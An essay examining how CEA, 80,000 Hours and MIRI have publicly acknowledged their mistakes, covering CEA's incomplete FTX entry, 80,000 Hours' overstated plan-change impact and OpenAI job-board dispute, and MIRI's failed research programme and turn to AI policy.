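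CEA's warning that its page is incomplete partly answers the auditor's objection, because readers who have seen it should not assume that CEA made only the mistakes listed. But the warning doesn't help when an entry is itself wrong, and wrong dates are the most misleading errors of this kind. When CEA dates a problem "2016 - 2019", it tells readers that the problem is over. At one point it claimed to have had too many projects only until 2016. It also dated its failure to send regular updates to EA Funds donors to 2019 and earlier, but the auditor, one of those donors, was still getting only sporadic emails in 2022. Even if the new managers of EA Funds were at fault by then, a donor reading the page would have wrongly believed that the problem had been fixed.

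Still, "worse than nothing" seems too strong. The page gave the auditor dated claims to test, and CEA corrected several that failed. The auditor conceded in a footnote that the page was useful as a record of how CEA describes its mistakes. Without it, a reader would have had to start from scattered forum threads, as the auditor often did anyway.

They disagreed more deeply about who should receive bad news. Dalton said that CEA's board and funders gave it critical feedback about once a week and reviewed his performance every year. He was unsure that public evaluations were worth the staff time, partly because much of the evidence was hard to share. He thought an evaluation of EA Grants in particular would teach other grantmakers little, because the program had obvious problems and had made no grants for about three years.

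This is a reasonable position for a small organization, but the history of EA Grants counts against it. In the spring of 2018 Nick Beckstead was a trustee of CEA and had led Open Philanthropy's investigation for its grant to CEA. He publicly advised people with small projects to apply to EA Grants, which was not taking open applications then. If the private channels had been working, he of all people should have known that. CEA's board has become more active since, and one trustee is now responsible for reviewing the executive director's performance, but outsiders can't tell how much this trustee learns.

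CEA has responded to its broken commitments mainly by making fewer of them. By default, it no longer shares timelines or budgets until it is reasonably confident it can keep to them. The auditor objected that other groups would still have to plan around CEA, but with worse information, and proposed that CEA publish a list of its commitments instead. Dalton replied that this was not a priority. The new policy should spare people some disappointment, but it also makes CEA harder to check, because the audit worked by comparing public promises with results.

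CEA links to the audit near the bottom of its mistakes page, under the heading "Another perspective", and describes it as thorough. Few organizations would do this. The audit covers most of what CEA left out up to 2022.

### The FTX entry

The audit came out two months before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, so it doesn't cover the collapse. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the largest donors to effective altruism. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported that government investigators were looking into whether FTX had lent its customers' money to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud a year after the bankruptcy.

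CEA had closer ties to Bankman-Fried than most charities he supported did. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, he was on CEA's board until 2019, and CEA did not answer repeated requests to explain why he left. Beckstead later ran Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in less than nine months of 2022. TIME also reported that, from 2018 onward, people repeatedly warned the movement's leaders that Bankman-Fried was unethical and negligent in running Alameda, and that the leaders apparently dismissed the warnings.

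In a two-paragraph entry on its page, CEA says that FTX's collapse caused enormous harm to FTX's customers and has led CEA and others to reflect on their principles. It then describes an investigation by the law firm Mintz into the relationship between FTX and Effective Ventures, the legal entity that CEA belonged to. After dozens of interviews and a review of tens of thousands of messages and documents, Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. CEA does not name anything that it did wrong, and the entry lacks the "How we fell short" section that most of the others have.

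The finding seems solid. Halperin (2023), commenting on behalf of the investigators, pointed out that it fitted the testimony of three of Bankman-Fried's associates at his trial, who said that only they and he had known. But the finding covers only whether anyone at Effective Ventures knew about a crime. Its leaders could still have ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried's character, or relied too heavily on his money and reputation. Readers of a mistakes page would want to know whether they had, and CEA does not raise either question. It does not mention the warnings, Bankman-Fried's seat on its board, or the settlement that Effective Ventures had reached over FTX money. CEA certainly knew of the settlement, because its account of the investigation repeats almost word for word a passage from *EV updates*, which covered both the investigation and the settlement. Zachary Robinson published that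 statement in December 2023 and became CEA's chief executive two months later.

CEA could have written the entry differently, as another one on the same page shows. It concerns complaints that a man in the community had made several women uncomfortable. There too Effective Ventures hired an outside law firm, but CEA says plainly that the steps its own staff took in 2021 "weren't adequate". The only mistake on the page that CEA connects with FTX is about the EA Forum. In early 2023, as people argued about the scandal, posts about the community crowded out other subjects, and CEA regrets not having done more to make them less prominent. (80,000 Hours, which was part of the same legal entity, has an FTX entry of its own.)

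The caution is understandable, since Effective Ventures was dealing with a bankruptcy and a settlement, and admitting fault might have been expensive. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, a later post, describes another difficulty, that of acknowledging the harm people suffered while distinguishing mistakes from "reasonable decisions that had serious costs". It still says outright that Effective Ventures "made mistakes that negatively affected the community", and in the next sentence repeats that Mintz found no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud. CEA's page includes only the Mintz finding, although the two statements are compatible.

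It will probably stay that way, because CEA now warns in a banner at the top of the page that the page "is not actively maintained". CEA gives January 2024 as the date of the last update, but the page also records Robinson's arrival in February, so somebody either wrote that line in advance or changed the page without changing the date. One heading still dates a problem from 2021 to the "present", although CEA says in the paragraph below it that it began to fix the problem in August 2022.

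## 80,000 Hours: a career adviser's mistakes page and its end

Like CEA, 80,000 Hours no longer maintains its mistakes page. The career adviser runs a website, a podcast, a video channel, one-to-one advising and a job board. 80,000 Hours (2026) describes its audience as English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, and its current focus as the dangers of advanced AI. In 2024 it spent about $10.4 million, held 1,317 advising calls and listed almost 5,500 jobs (80,000 Hours, 2025).

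Mistakes are hard to spot in career advising because people who take bad advice may not realize it for years and may never tell the adviser. In one of the page's smaller entries, for example, 80,000 Hours reports that in early 2018, after talking to people in AI safety, it concluded that it had misjudged how strong a student had to be to become a researcher in the field. Some people it had advised in 2017 were still following the old recommendation, but 80,000 Hours was not sure enough of the new one to suggest that they switch.

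### A page built from reviews

80,000 Hours has published reviews of its progress since 2012, at first about every six months and later usually once a year. In an older index of these reviews, it explained that it shared them "so that others can learn from our mistakes". The mistakes page collects the errors and groups them by review. For example, the mistakes chapter in the detailed review of 2018 and the 2018 part of the mistakes page both begin with 80,000 Hours' failure to update its writing on career capital.

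80,000 Hours seems to have copied some entries onto the page from elsewhere without much editing. A 2016 entry called "Challenges hiring" refers to a section on workshops that is not on the page, and mentions that a new employee used to sing opera professionally. 80,000 Hours also lists many errors that hurt only itself, a kind that GiveWell and CEA mostly leave out of their own pages. For example, it estimates that setting up a London office took perhaps 200 hours of its chief executive's time.

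Grouping the entries by year lets readers see when a problem comes back. In December 2017, 80,000 Hours admitted that its advice about career capital, meaning the skills and connections that help someone later, had led some readers to focus on options such as consulting, which it thought were rarely the best start for people who wanted to work on its top problems. It planned to publish a clarification in January and rewrite its guide later in 2018. In the next year's entry, it reported that it had drafted two major articles but published neither, and that the old article was still misrepresenting its views.

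80,000 Hours titled its 2017 entry "People misunderstand our views on career capital", which puts the fault on readers. In the text, it accepts much more of the blame, saying that it had overemphasized flexibility and put consulting at the top of a career ranking.

80,000 Hours is less forthcoming about the cause in an entry from 2015. It regrets having let people associate it too closely with earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. It says this was hard to avoid because the press loved the idea, though it could have done more to correct the impression. But the press loved the idea partly because 80,000 Hours had pitched it. In an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022, co-founder Benjamin Todd recalled that the founders had chosen earning to give as their news story in 2011. They had a philosophy paper arguing that a banker who donates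 could do more good than a charity worker, and they looked for a press officer to help them promote it.

### Impact overstated by a factor of two

80,000 Hours judges its success largely by "plan changes", cases where someone changed career plans because of its work. It used to rate each one by how much good it expected to result. According to *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*, it had tracked over 130 changes rated 10 and had decided to pursue more of those rated 100. Changes rated 100 usually involved more senior jobs, and 80,000 Hours thought they did about ten times as much good as those rated 10. Donors and researchers typically told it that getting someone into such a job one to three years sooner was worth over $1 million in extra donations.

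These ratings depend on what the person would have done without 80,000 Hours. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, went back to some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review and asked them more detailed questions about this. Some credited 80,000 Hours with a significantly smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that 80,000 Hours' impact on the plan changes it tracked was half what the 2018 evaluation had claimed.

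80,000 Hours then reexamined its old ratings, and five changes it had rated 100 or more did not meet its new standard. It calls this the most important mistake it found in 2019. It had been too ready to believe that it had changed the direction of someone's career, especially when the person already had ties to effective altruism and might have made the same move anyway. It also found that when it took credit for speeding up a career move, it had not properly allowed for what the person would have learned in the meantime. Its estimates of opportunity cost were confused, which probably made its work look more cost-effective than it was.

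The year before, in 2018, 80,000 Hours had noticed an error in the same rating system that made its results look worse than they were. Its standard for a rating of 10 had drifted upward, so it thought it had reported about 20 percent too few of these changes. 80,000 Hours found this error itself, while someone outside the organization found the larger one that made its results look better. This may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if people look harder for errors when the results disappoint them.

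To address this, 80,000 Hours spent about one full-time employee's work in 2019 on two new ways of evaluating plan changes. The first investigates more closely the few changes that account for most of the expected value. The second is quicker and applies fixed criteria to a wider range of cases. 80,000 Hours was still introducing the second when it wrote the entry, and it warned that the new methods still missed a substantial part of its impact.

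This admission is candid by the standards of such pages. It gives the size of the error, its cause and the name of the person who found it, though not how many people Cotra interviewed. 80,000 Hours prepared the 2019 review in November of that year but held it back until it had heard from some of its largest donors, and released it in April 2020. It had done the same with the 2018 review, so it presented the inflated figures in a document that also set out its fundraising needs.

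The admission does not seem to have hurt 80,000 Hours much. Open Philanthropy already knew about the error and kept funding the charity. The Wikipedia article *80,000 Hours* puts Open Philanthropy's total support at over $20 million up to 2025, more than any other donor's. A funder that does its own checking probably has less reason to punish a charity for confirming an error the funder had already found.

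### The entry about AI

The first entry under the November 2020 review concerns the impression 80,000 Hours gave its most engaged readers, between about 2017 and 2019, that it cared about AI almost to the exclusion of other work on the long-term future. To find out how far this impression differed from the staff's views, Brenton Mayer, who later became interim chief executive, informally polled several people who were very involved in effective altruism. He asked them what they thought 80,000 Hours believed, then asked the staff for their own views.

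The readers thought 80,000 Hours valued careers in AI, relative to other long-term priorities, two to five times more highly than it did. They also thought it wanted about twice as large a share of the movement's labor to go into AI as it actually did. These numbers are rough because so few people were polled.

80,000 Hours tried to correct the impression by publishing broader lists of problems and careers, and a podcast episode that aired doubts about the movement's focus on AI. It decided against announcing that most people in the movement should not work on AI, because AI safety was still its top priority and a similar post about earning to give had once come across much more strongly than 80,000 Hours intended.

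The correction seems to have gone too far. In a note at the top of the entry, 80,000 Hours says that as of July 2022 its recent content was more likely to have *under*emphasized how important it thought AI was. 80,000 Hours has no separate entry for this opposite mistake, and does not estimate its size or say whether anyone chose a different career because of it.

Less than three years later, 80,000 Hours decided to put its proactive effort into AI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) said the organization would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.) The main reason it gave was that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It acknowledged that it was "taking a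 bet" and that some people would disagree.

In the announcement, 80,000 Hours traces the priority to 2016, when AI first topped its list of problems, and concedes that its effort on the subject had varied since then. It also says it did not have enough staff to cover AI safety well while covering everything else. It does not revisit the 2020 entry or the 2022 note, and readers who remembered that episode might reasonably have asked whether trying to look less focused on AI had slowed it down. In a reply to comments that addressed the underlying problem but not the earlier correction, Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours hoped the explicit focus would make the site clearer about what the organization considered most pressing.

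The 2020 entry may have been accurate when it was written, because readers apparently did misunderstand what 80,000 Hours thought at the time. An organization can correct a false impression of its views and later come to hold a similar view. But the entry's title still describes readers as having thought 80,000 Hours was much more focused on AI "than we actually are". That would badly mislead someone reading it today, since 80,000 Hours now ranks the risks from advanced AI as the most pressing problems in the world by a considerable margin.

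80,000 Hours handled a later change to the announcement better, giving both the old wording and the reason for the change in a footnote. The footnote says that the page referred to AGI "by 2030" until January 2026, rather than within a decade, and that 80,000 Hours now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than earlier.

### Bankman-Fried and the biology advice

Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of 80,000 Hours' best-known examples of earning to give. The organization had told his story on its website and interviewed him on its podcast. Soon after FTX went bankrupt, 80,000 Hours' *Why being open to changing our minds is especially important right now* (2022) told newsletter readers "We failed to see this coming" and promised to examine where the organization had been wrong.

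In its mistakes entry, 80,000 Hours says that it should not have featured Sam Bankman-Fried prominently and that it deeply regrets doing so. CEA admits less in its own FTX entry. 80,000 Hours has removed most references to him but kept his story and the podcast page as a public record, with notes about FTX's collapse. It does not say what it could have found out about him beforehand, so we cannot tell whether it was careless or unlucky. It says it has updated its vetting of such stories but does not explain how. It also leaves out that he was one of its significant donors, a fact mentioned in Wikipedia's article and relevant to readers wondering why it had promoted him.

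80,000 Hours later drew some lessons elsewhere, in the 2023 edition of its career guide, which puts more emphasis on avoiding harm and discusses Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale.

The next entry is two sentences long but may describe the most dangerous error on the page. In an advising call before 2019, 80,000 Hours was too relaxed about the risks of some biological research. The person it advised published research to advance their career and later regretted it, believing the work might help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies. 80,000 Hours does not identify the research or give a remedy.

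Some of this vagueness is justified, because a fuller description could lead other people to the research. But 80,000 Hours could have said whether it had changed how its advisers talk about biology, or checked whether they had given anyone else similar advice, without revealing anything dangerous. The next entry, about several abandoned searches for an office, is about twice as long.

### The dispute over OpenAI jobs

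In 2024, a member of the EA Forum called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. According to the critic, it provided far less and disbanded the team after one of its leaders left. OpenAI had also used agreements that prevented former employees from criticizing it, and several people had left because they no longer trusted it to act responsibly. The critic accepted that some people might still do good there, but only if they understood the company well and had a plan for dealing with its culture, and a job board could not select for such people.

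Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that he too had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritize preventing an existential catastrophe, but he wanted to keep some of the listings. The board recommended particular jobs, he said, not the organizations offering them. Since the recent news about OpenAI, he had listed only its jobs in information security and those directly concerned with safety. He also argued that even if OpenAI was reckless, it was better for the world that nobody stole its models, so protecting them was useful work.

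The critic regarded the security jobs as defensible but pressed Barnes on the others, arguing that OpenAI could call a job "alignment" when it mainly involved improving products, and that an applicant would struggle to tell the difference. Barnes said he already declined to list some OpenAI jobs with a safety label. He had begun to judge jobs by their team, and would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI made its stated goal less about safety. The critic thought this still relied too heavily on descriptions written by a company that had broken its promises.

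Other readers doubted that people would distinguish between recommending a job and endorsing an employer. 80,000 Hours told visitors to the board that its jobs were "handpicked" to help them tackle the world's most pressing problems. One commenter suspected that disclaimers might even make a job look better, since people would wonder why 80,000 Hours had listed it despite the dangers. Another suggested one section for employers that 80,000 Hours could endorse and another for jobs it considered useful at employers it could not. Barnes's defenders answered that a harmful organization can have very valuable jobs, and that 80,000 Hours should recommend those jobs on their merits.

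Barnes's position is coherent, and security work is a good example of a job that could be worth doing at a company one distrusts. The critic has the better argument about the alignment jobs, because an outsider has little evidence besides the company's own statements. 80,000 Hours could have surveyed readers to find out how many took a listing as an endorsement, but neither side had such a survey.

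In the same exchange, Barnes admitted his mistake in posting a vague disclaimer about OpenAI on the job board while the news was breaking and then neglecting to improve it. He soon changed it. His account of the earlier policy was less complete. He said that the board used to include jobs with a looser connection to safety, but a commenter quoted a February 2024 statement by his colleague Benjamin Hilton. Hilton had written that working at an AI company, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers, and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs.

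80,000 Hours had already admitted to a similar problem in 2015, when it wrote on its mistakes page that some early articles could have suggested that taking a harmful job was acceptable if it brought indirect benefits. But by 2024 it had stopped adding to the page, and the OpenAI dispute does not appear there. The dispute is also missing from the long 2025 review, which covers the period but mentions Barnes only for his work on directing the board toward AI.

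80,000 Hours also revised its article on whether to work at a leading AI company, most recently in August 2024 according to its list of posts. In *Clearwater's quick takes*, a forum user noticed that the article's tone had shifted significantly and saw no acknowledgment of the change. Readers who had followed the older advice into an AI company would have had to compare the versions themselves to see what had changed.

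### What replaced the page

80,000 Hours originally introduced its mistakes page as a selection of lessons and left open the possibility of adding more. In a notice now on the page, it says that it last updated the page in early 2023, that it still reflects on its mistakes internally, and that its reviews are the best source of its public thinking about its activities.

The date is not quite right. The older copy gives Cotra's employer as Open Philanthropy, and the current one uses Coefficient Giving, a name introduced in November 2025. So someone has edited the entry on overstated impact since then, without saying whether the unfinished evaluation system was completed.

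The first review after the notice's date covers 2023 to mid-2025 and has no section on mistakes. 80,000 Hours considered not publishing the review because it was not raising money. It settled on a "minimal version" without opinionated reflections, and warned that the result was more positive than it would otherwise have been, partly because challenges are harder to write about clearly. Readers looking for mistakes therefore cannot rely on the review, although it is supposed to replace the mistakes page.

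The review contains one substantial disappointment. Over two and a half years, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and sponsored YouTube videos. It says the results generally met or exceeded its expectations, but a 2025 analysis suggested that the ads were not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It is cutting its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

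80,000 Hours' later review gives less detail about a marketing error than its mistakes page gives about an older one. In 2019, the organization removed a newsletter signup from its homepage. On the mistakes page, it names the employee responsible, says that he was overconfident and should have analyzed the data first, and reports that signups fell by about 40 percent for eight months. The later review includes the amount spent on advertising, but not how far the results fell short or whether anyone could have discovered the problem sooner.

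Readers can still find some problems in the figures. From 2022 to 2024, 80,000 Hours' spending rose by 56 percent while the time people spent with its content rose by 30 percent, so the cost per hour went up from about $15 to $18. This measure is crude because the spending also paid for advising and the job board, but the review reports the growth in hours without comparing it to the growth in spending.

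80,000 Hours was more open about such things when it was asking for money. In a discussion of its fundraising documents after it announced its plan to leave Effective Ventures, it answered questions about a list of "current challenges" that included diminishing returns from its efforts to attract people to advising. Its 2019 review also included arguments against funding it. 80,000 Hours seems to have written these weaknesses down because of its donors.

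80,000 Hours has since shortened its reviews further, replacing the more in-depth ones with brief updates every six months, according to its current index, *Organisational reviews*. The first, *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025, reports that the job board missed its target for clicks because the team was busy with something else, and that employers were receiving more weak applicants through the board. It does not say by how much the board missed the target.

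80,000 Hours has continued to admit some mistakes. In January 2024 it published a blog post called "An apology for our mistake with the book giveaway", and on the giveaway's page it acknowledges that it once failed to fulfill orders and says it has improved its systems. But the apology is neither on the mistakes page nor in the 2025 review's list of posts about major announcements.

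## MIRI says its main research programme failed, then changes its purpose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made its best-known admission in December 2020, when it announced that the research programme its leaders cared about most had largely failed. Almost nobody outside MIRI had seen that research, whereas most of the errors on the mistakes pages of GiveWell, CEA and 80,000 Hours affected people outside the organization, who could compare an entry with what had happened to them. About three years after the announcement, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research.

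### An alternative to gradient descent

MIRI called 2017 a big transitional year because its new projects relied much more on hands-on programming. Since 2014 it had pursued agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an AI system could reason reliably about itself and about a world that contains it. MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers within two years, and by late December donations for the expansion had passed the last of the three targets in its *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017).

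MIRI intended the new work to lead to an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train nearly all modern AI. In this method, a program measures how far a system's output is from what developers want, adjusts the system's numerical parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting systems can be very capable, but nobody designs their internal workings, and researchers struggle to tell what goals, if any, a system has acquired.

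Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, compared the problem to evolution in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, yet people use birth control because their evolved drives only roughly match reproductive success. He feared that gradient descent would likewise produce a powerful AI with internal goals different from those its developers had trained it to pursue.

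MIRI therefore looked for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", meaning a new basic method for getting a machine to search for good solutions. People would understand from the start how the method worked, so they could aim it at a task they chose. It had to be useful for about as wide a range of problems as machine learning, but did not have to be faster or cheaper. MIRI also tried to build parts of thinking in a transparent form without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and ran experiments on specific alignment problems. Its staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

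Soares did not expect this research to help with practical tasks, such as sorting pictures of cats, any time soon. He judged its progress by "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now learn to handle. He conceded that for the time being people would have to judge such progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations to support them. But he was optimistic about the programme, and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

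### Why MIRI kept its results private

In the same post, Soares wrote that MIRI had recently made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results to itself unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit.

One reason was speed, since Soares thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and that explaining them took time away from having new ones. He also worried that a better understanding of alignment might help other people build powerful AI sooner. Some discoveries would not have this effect. Interval arithmetic, for instance, shows a programmer how large a calculation's rounding error could be, but does not make the calculation any faster. Other discoveries might be more like probability theory, which is not enough to build a system that recognizes cats but helped researchers invent such systems.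 Soares thought it was very hard to know in advance which kind a new idea would be.

He also said that MIRI's researchers, himself included, had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that no one would share anything outside the group without a long process.

Soares said he expected secrecy to have substantial disadvantages. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less scientific feedback from outside, and would have more trouble raising money because donors could not see whether its work was worth supporting. But he thought that, on balance, secrecy would speed up the research significantly.

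Fundraising soon became harder, although secrecy may not have been the only reason. MIRI (2018) opened its yearly fundraiser four days after the post and raised $946,981 from 345 donors, short of its second target of $1.2 million. In MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), a staff member wrote that supporters lacked the data to compare MIRI with other places to give. Several donors had told him this or made a related complaint before MIRI admitted that the programme was failing. The review also mentioned changes in US tax law.

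### From "steady progress" to failure

In December 2019, MIRI (2019) asked donors for $1 million to keep growing. It had hired eight researchers since the end of 2017, with a ninth due in February, and expected to add around ten more by the end of 2021. Soares reported that research had moved more slowly than expected, but he had a sense of "steady progress" and felt less confused each week than the week before. In one example, the researchers realized that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated.

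Soares also admitted he was disappointed, since he had expected more exciting results by then. But he still expected to see some "reasonably soon", and MIRI said it remained optimistic about turning more hours of research into faster progress.

A year later, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He explained that this meant neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, had enough hope in the research to keep focusing their main efforts on it. This was a judgment about the programme's prospects, and Soares did not describe a failed experiment or a disproved theorem.

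He offered three possible causes: MIRI had done the work badly, the subject was inherently too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. He did not say which he thought most likely. He and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was too slow. They believed that researchers had to solve alignment before anyone built AGI, so a promising approach was not worth continuing if it would take too long.

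Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory, and some staff were trying to rescue the projects. Others moved on to different experiments, and some left because MIRI was turning away from the work that suited them. MIRI did not say how many left. It was considering several replacements for the programme, including hosting a collection of different research approaches, but had not chosen a new strategy.

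MIRI described its earlier optimism fairly, quoting the phrase "steady progress" and mentioning the disappointment of 2019. It left out that it had expected exciting results soon and had planned to hire ten more people. Those details would have shown readers how quickly its leaders had changed their minds, which matters to anyone deciding how much to trust their next forecast.

After the failure, MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals and said their own next projects were unlikely to resemble work that was popular elsewhere. Their position is consistent, because one approach can fail without making others more likely to succeed. But they had just been too optimistic about their own programme, and they gave no reason for readers to trust their judgment of other people's work.

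### A failure that grew in the retelling

The announcement covered only the programme that MIRI had started in 2017. MIRI was running many other projects at the same time, and it named two as its most interesting public work of 2020. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. The other was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of how to reason when all the possibilities under consideration may be false.

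Some readers missed this limit. One wrote on a forum that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations, and a MIRI employee replied that MIRI was scaling back only the newer research. The reader explained that he had used "agent foundations" broadly, to mean any research into what agency is. His confusion was understandable, because Soares had written in 2018 that the new research addressed the same sort of problem as the old, from new angles.

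In a 2022 forum discussion, a MIRI employee said that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. A reader asked whether MIRI's older theoretical work had also hit a dead end. The employee answered that some researchers were still pursuing it but that, as he understood it, the work was producing results too slowly to matter in time. This complaint was broader than the one in 2020 because it included research that MIRI considered successful on its own terms.

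Later summaries omit the distinction entirely. Longterm Wiki's *MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)* describes MIRI as turning to policy "after acknowledging research failure", which implies that a single admission covered everything.

MIRI has also simplified its history. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* says that MIRI's main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research on building very capable AI without a catastrophe. Its January 2024 strategy update had given a less flattering account, saying that the original goal in 2000 was to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He concluded that he had been "completely wrong", and MIRI changed its focus around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities interested in reasoning and in threats to human survival. The fundraiser covers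 the failed research but omits the original goal, which was arguably a much more dangerous error.

### What outsiders can check

MIRI admitted the failure voluntarily, which is good reason to believe that its leaders meant what they said. Nobody outside MIRI had the evidence to expose the failure, and it could have kept reporting slow but steady progress for some time.

Outsiders can do very little with the statement, though, because each of the three possible causes has a different lesson. If MIRI carried out the work badly, another group could try the same idea with better management. If the subject was too difficult, the idea might need more people or more time than anybody has. If the theory was flawed, nobody should repeat it. MIRI has not published the research, so a scientist interested in alternatives to gradient descent cannot learn which ones it tried or where they broke down. (Redwood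 Research published the negative result of one of its projects.)

Secrecy may still have been reasonable. If the theory was partly right, as Soares hoped, publishing it could have been as risky in 2020 as in 2018. But MIRI could have said, without revealing technical ideas, how many people worked on the programme, what it cost, what they expected to achieve by when, and when the doubts began.

MIRI also did not revisit the secrecy policy, which Soares had expected to speed up the research. Two years later, he gave slow progress as one of his main reasons for losing hope. The policy may have helped, and the research may have been too hard. But Soares had also predicted that MIRI would get less outside criticism, and an outside critic might have caught a problem like a flawed theory. MIRI's later view of the policy would be useful to anyone considering a similar one.

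No later technical account seems to be public. The closest is an exchange in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, where a reader asked for a list of recent projects and their budgets. The reader suggested that if MIRI considered some projects too dangerous to describe, it could at least give the hours of work or the general type of project. The employee who had called MIRI's failed research push the right bet replied that MIRI published no complete list because it wanted to be free to try many unusual things without justifying each one at length, not because it feared speeding up AI. The employee added that donors who wanted to buy a known product should give MIRI less.

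The reader then asked which failures had been justifiable and what they showed about the team. The employee answered that projects need an owner with a clear and ambitious vision, that smaller and clearer projects succeed more often, and that MIRI's estimates of its chances are "pretty calibrated", but apologized that these lessons felt "sort of useless". Outsiders can't check the claim about calibration without seeing the estimates, and MIRI's public forecasts for the 2017 programme were too optimistic.

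The employee may have been talking about a different programme. He dated the push to 2020 and 2021, but MIRI started the failed research in 2017 and was giving up on it by December 2020. He may have misremembered the dates, or he may have meant a later project that MIRI has never publicly assessed.

Another commenter accused MIRI of being generally reluctant to admit mistakes, citing a review by Clara Collier in Asterisk Magazine. Collier had written that Yudkowsky was highly skeptical of neural networks for years, and that his conclusions did not change when they succeeded. She gave him credit for admitting the mistake. The employee answered that Yudkowsky's doubts about neural networks had never been central to his argument, which was that any sufficiently powerful AI would be very hard to make safe. (The commenter later added that he had misremembered parts of an old exchange with Yudkowsky.)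 The employee's answer is fair about the danger, but it is less helpful for judging MIRI's research, because the 2017 programme was a bet that somebody could find an alternative to training neural networks by gradient descent, the method that was already producing most of the progress.

### Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity"

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He argued that humanity was not going to solve alignment in time, but that people should still try to improve its odds of survival, however small. He called this dying with more dignity. He also warned readers not to abandon ethics or common sense just because the situation looked desperate.

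Yudkowsky's post was much harsher than MIRI's 2020 statement. Soares had written about one programme and left open the possibility of rescuing it. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and at least knew that it had not, and he dismissed leading researchers at other organizations by name. His post was more candid about how hopeless he felt, but it is less useful for understanding the research because it added nothing about why the 2017 programme had failed.

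He also left readers unsure how seriously to take the post. In a Q&A at the end, he called it an April Fools' joke, then made it fairly clear that he believed most of it. The title presented his own view as an announcement by MIRI, although MIRI had adopted no such strategy. Almost two years later, a commenter on MIRI's real strategy update was still complaining about the "fake" one. The commenter later apologized for the tone, and someone else replied that the April Fools' post had been needlessly confusing but not dishonest.

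An organization could hardly have published such a text, because staff who disagreed would have objected to signing it and donors would have asked whether the strategy was real. Yudkowsky could write it because he was speaking for himself, but MIRI's name was in the title, so MIRI also faced some of the consequences.

### Why policy came first

In its January 2024 update, MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research, a change it dated to 2023. Its main goal was an international agreement to stop progress toward AI smarter than people until humanity understood such systems much better. Harlan Stewart, who had recently joined the communications team, explained in MIRI's April newsletter that MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop.

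The pessimism came partly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, which had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years away. MIRI also said that the whole field, including MIRI itself, had made little progress compared with what the problem required.

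The hope came from the public's response. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote an article for TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. According to Stewart, the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House briefing. That December, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a forum on AI risk at the US Senate. Senator Chuck Schumer opened the forum by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI said it would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

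MIRI thought that its new strategy, policy work, was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. The argument depends on how well MIRI can estimate these chances, and it was new to policy work, though it knew a good deal about alignment research.

This reversed MIRI's policy, but MIRI did not say that the old policy had been wrong. In 2018, Soares had insisted that MIRI was not doing outreach, partly because most people worried about AGI were already doing it, and partly because he thought MIRI was better at research. In 2024, MIRI attributed the change to events and did not ask whether it could have approached politicians and the public sooner. It had mostly addressed technical audiences, so it had little evidence about how other people would respond.

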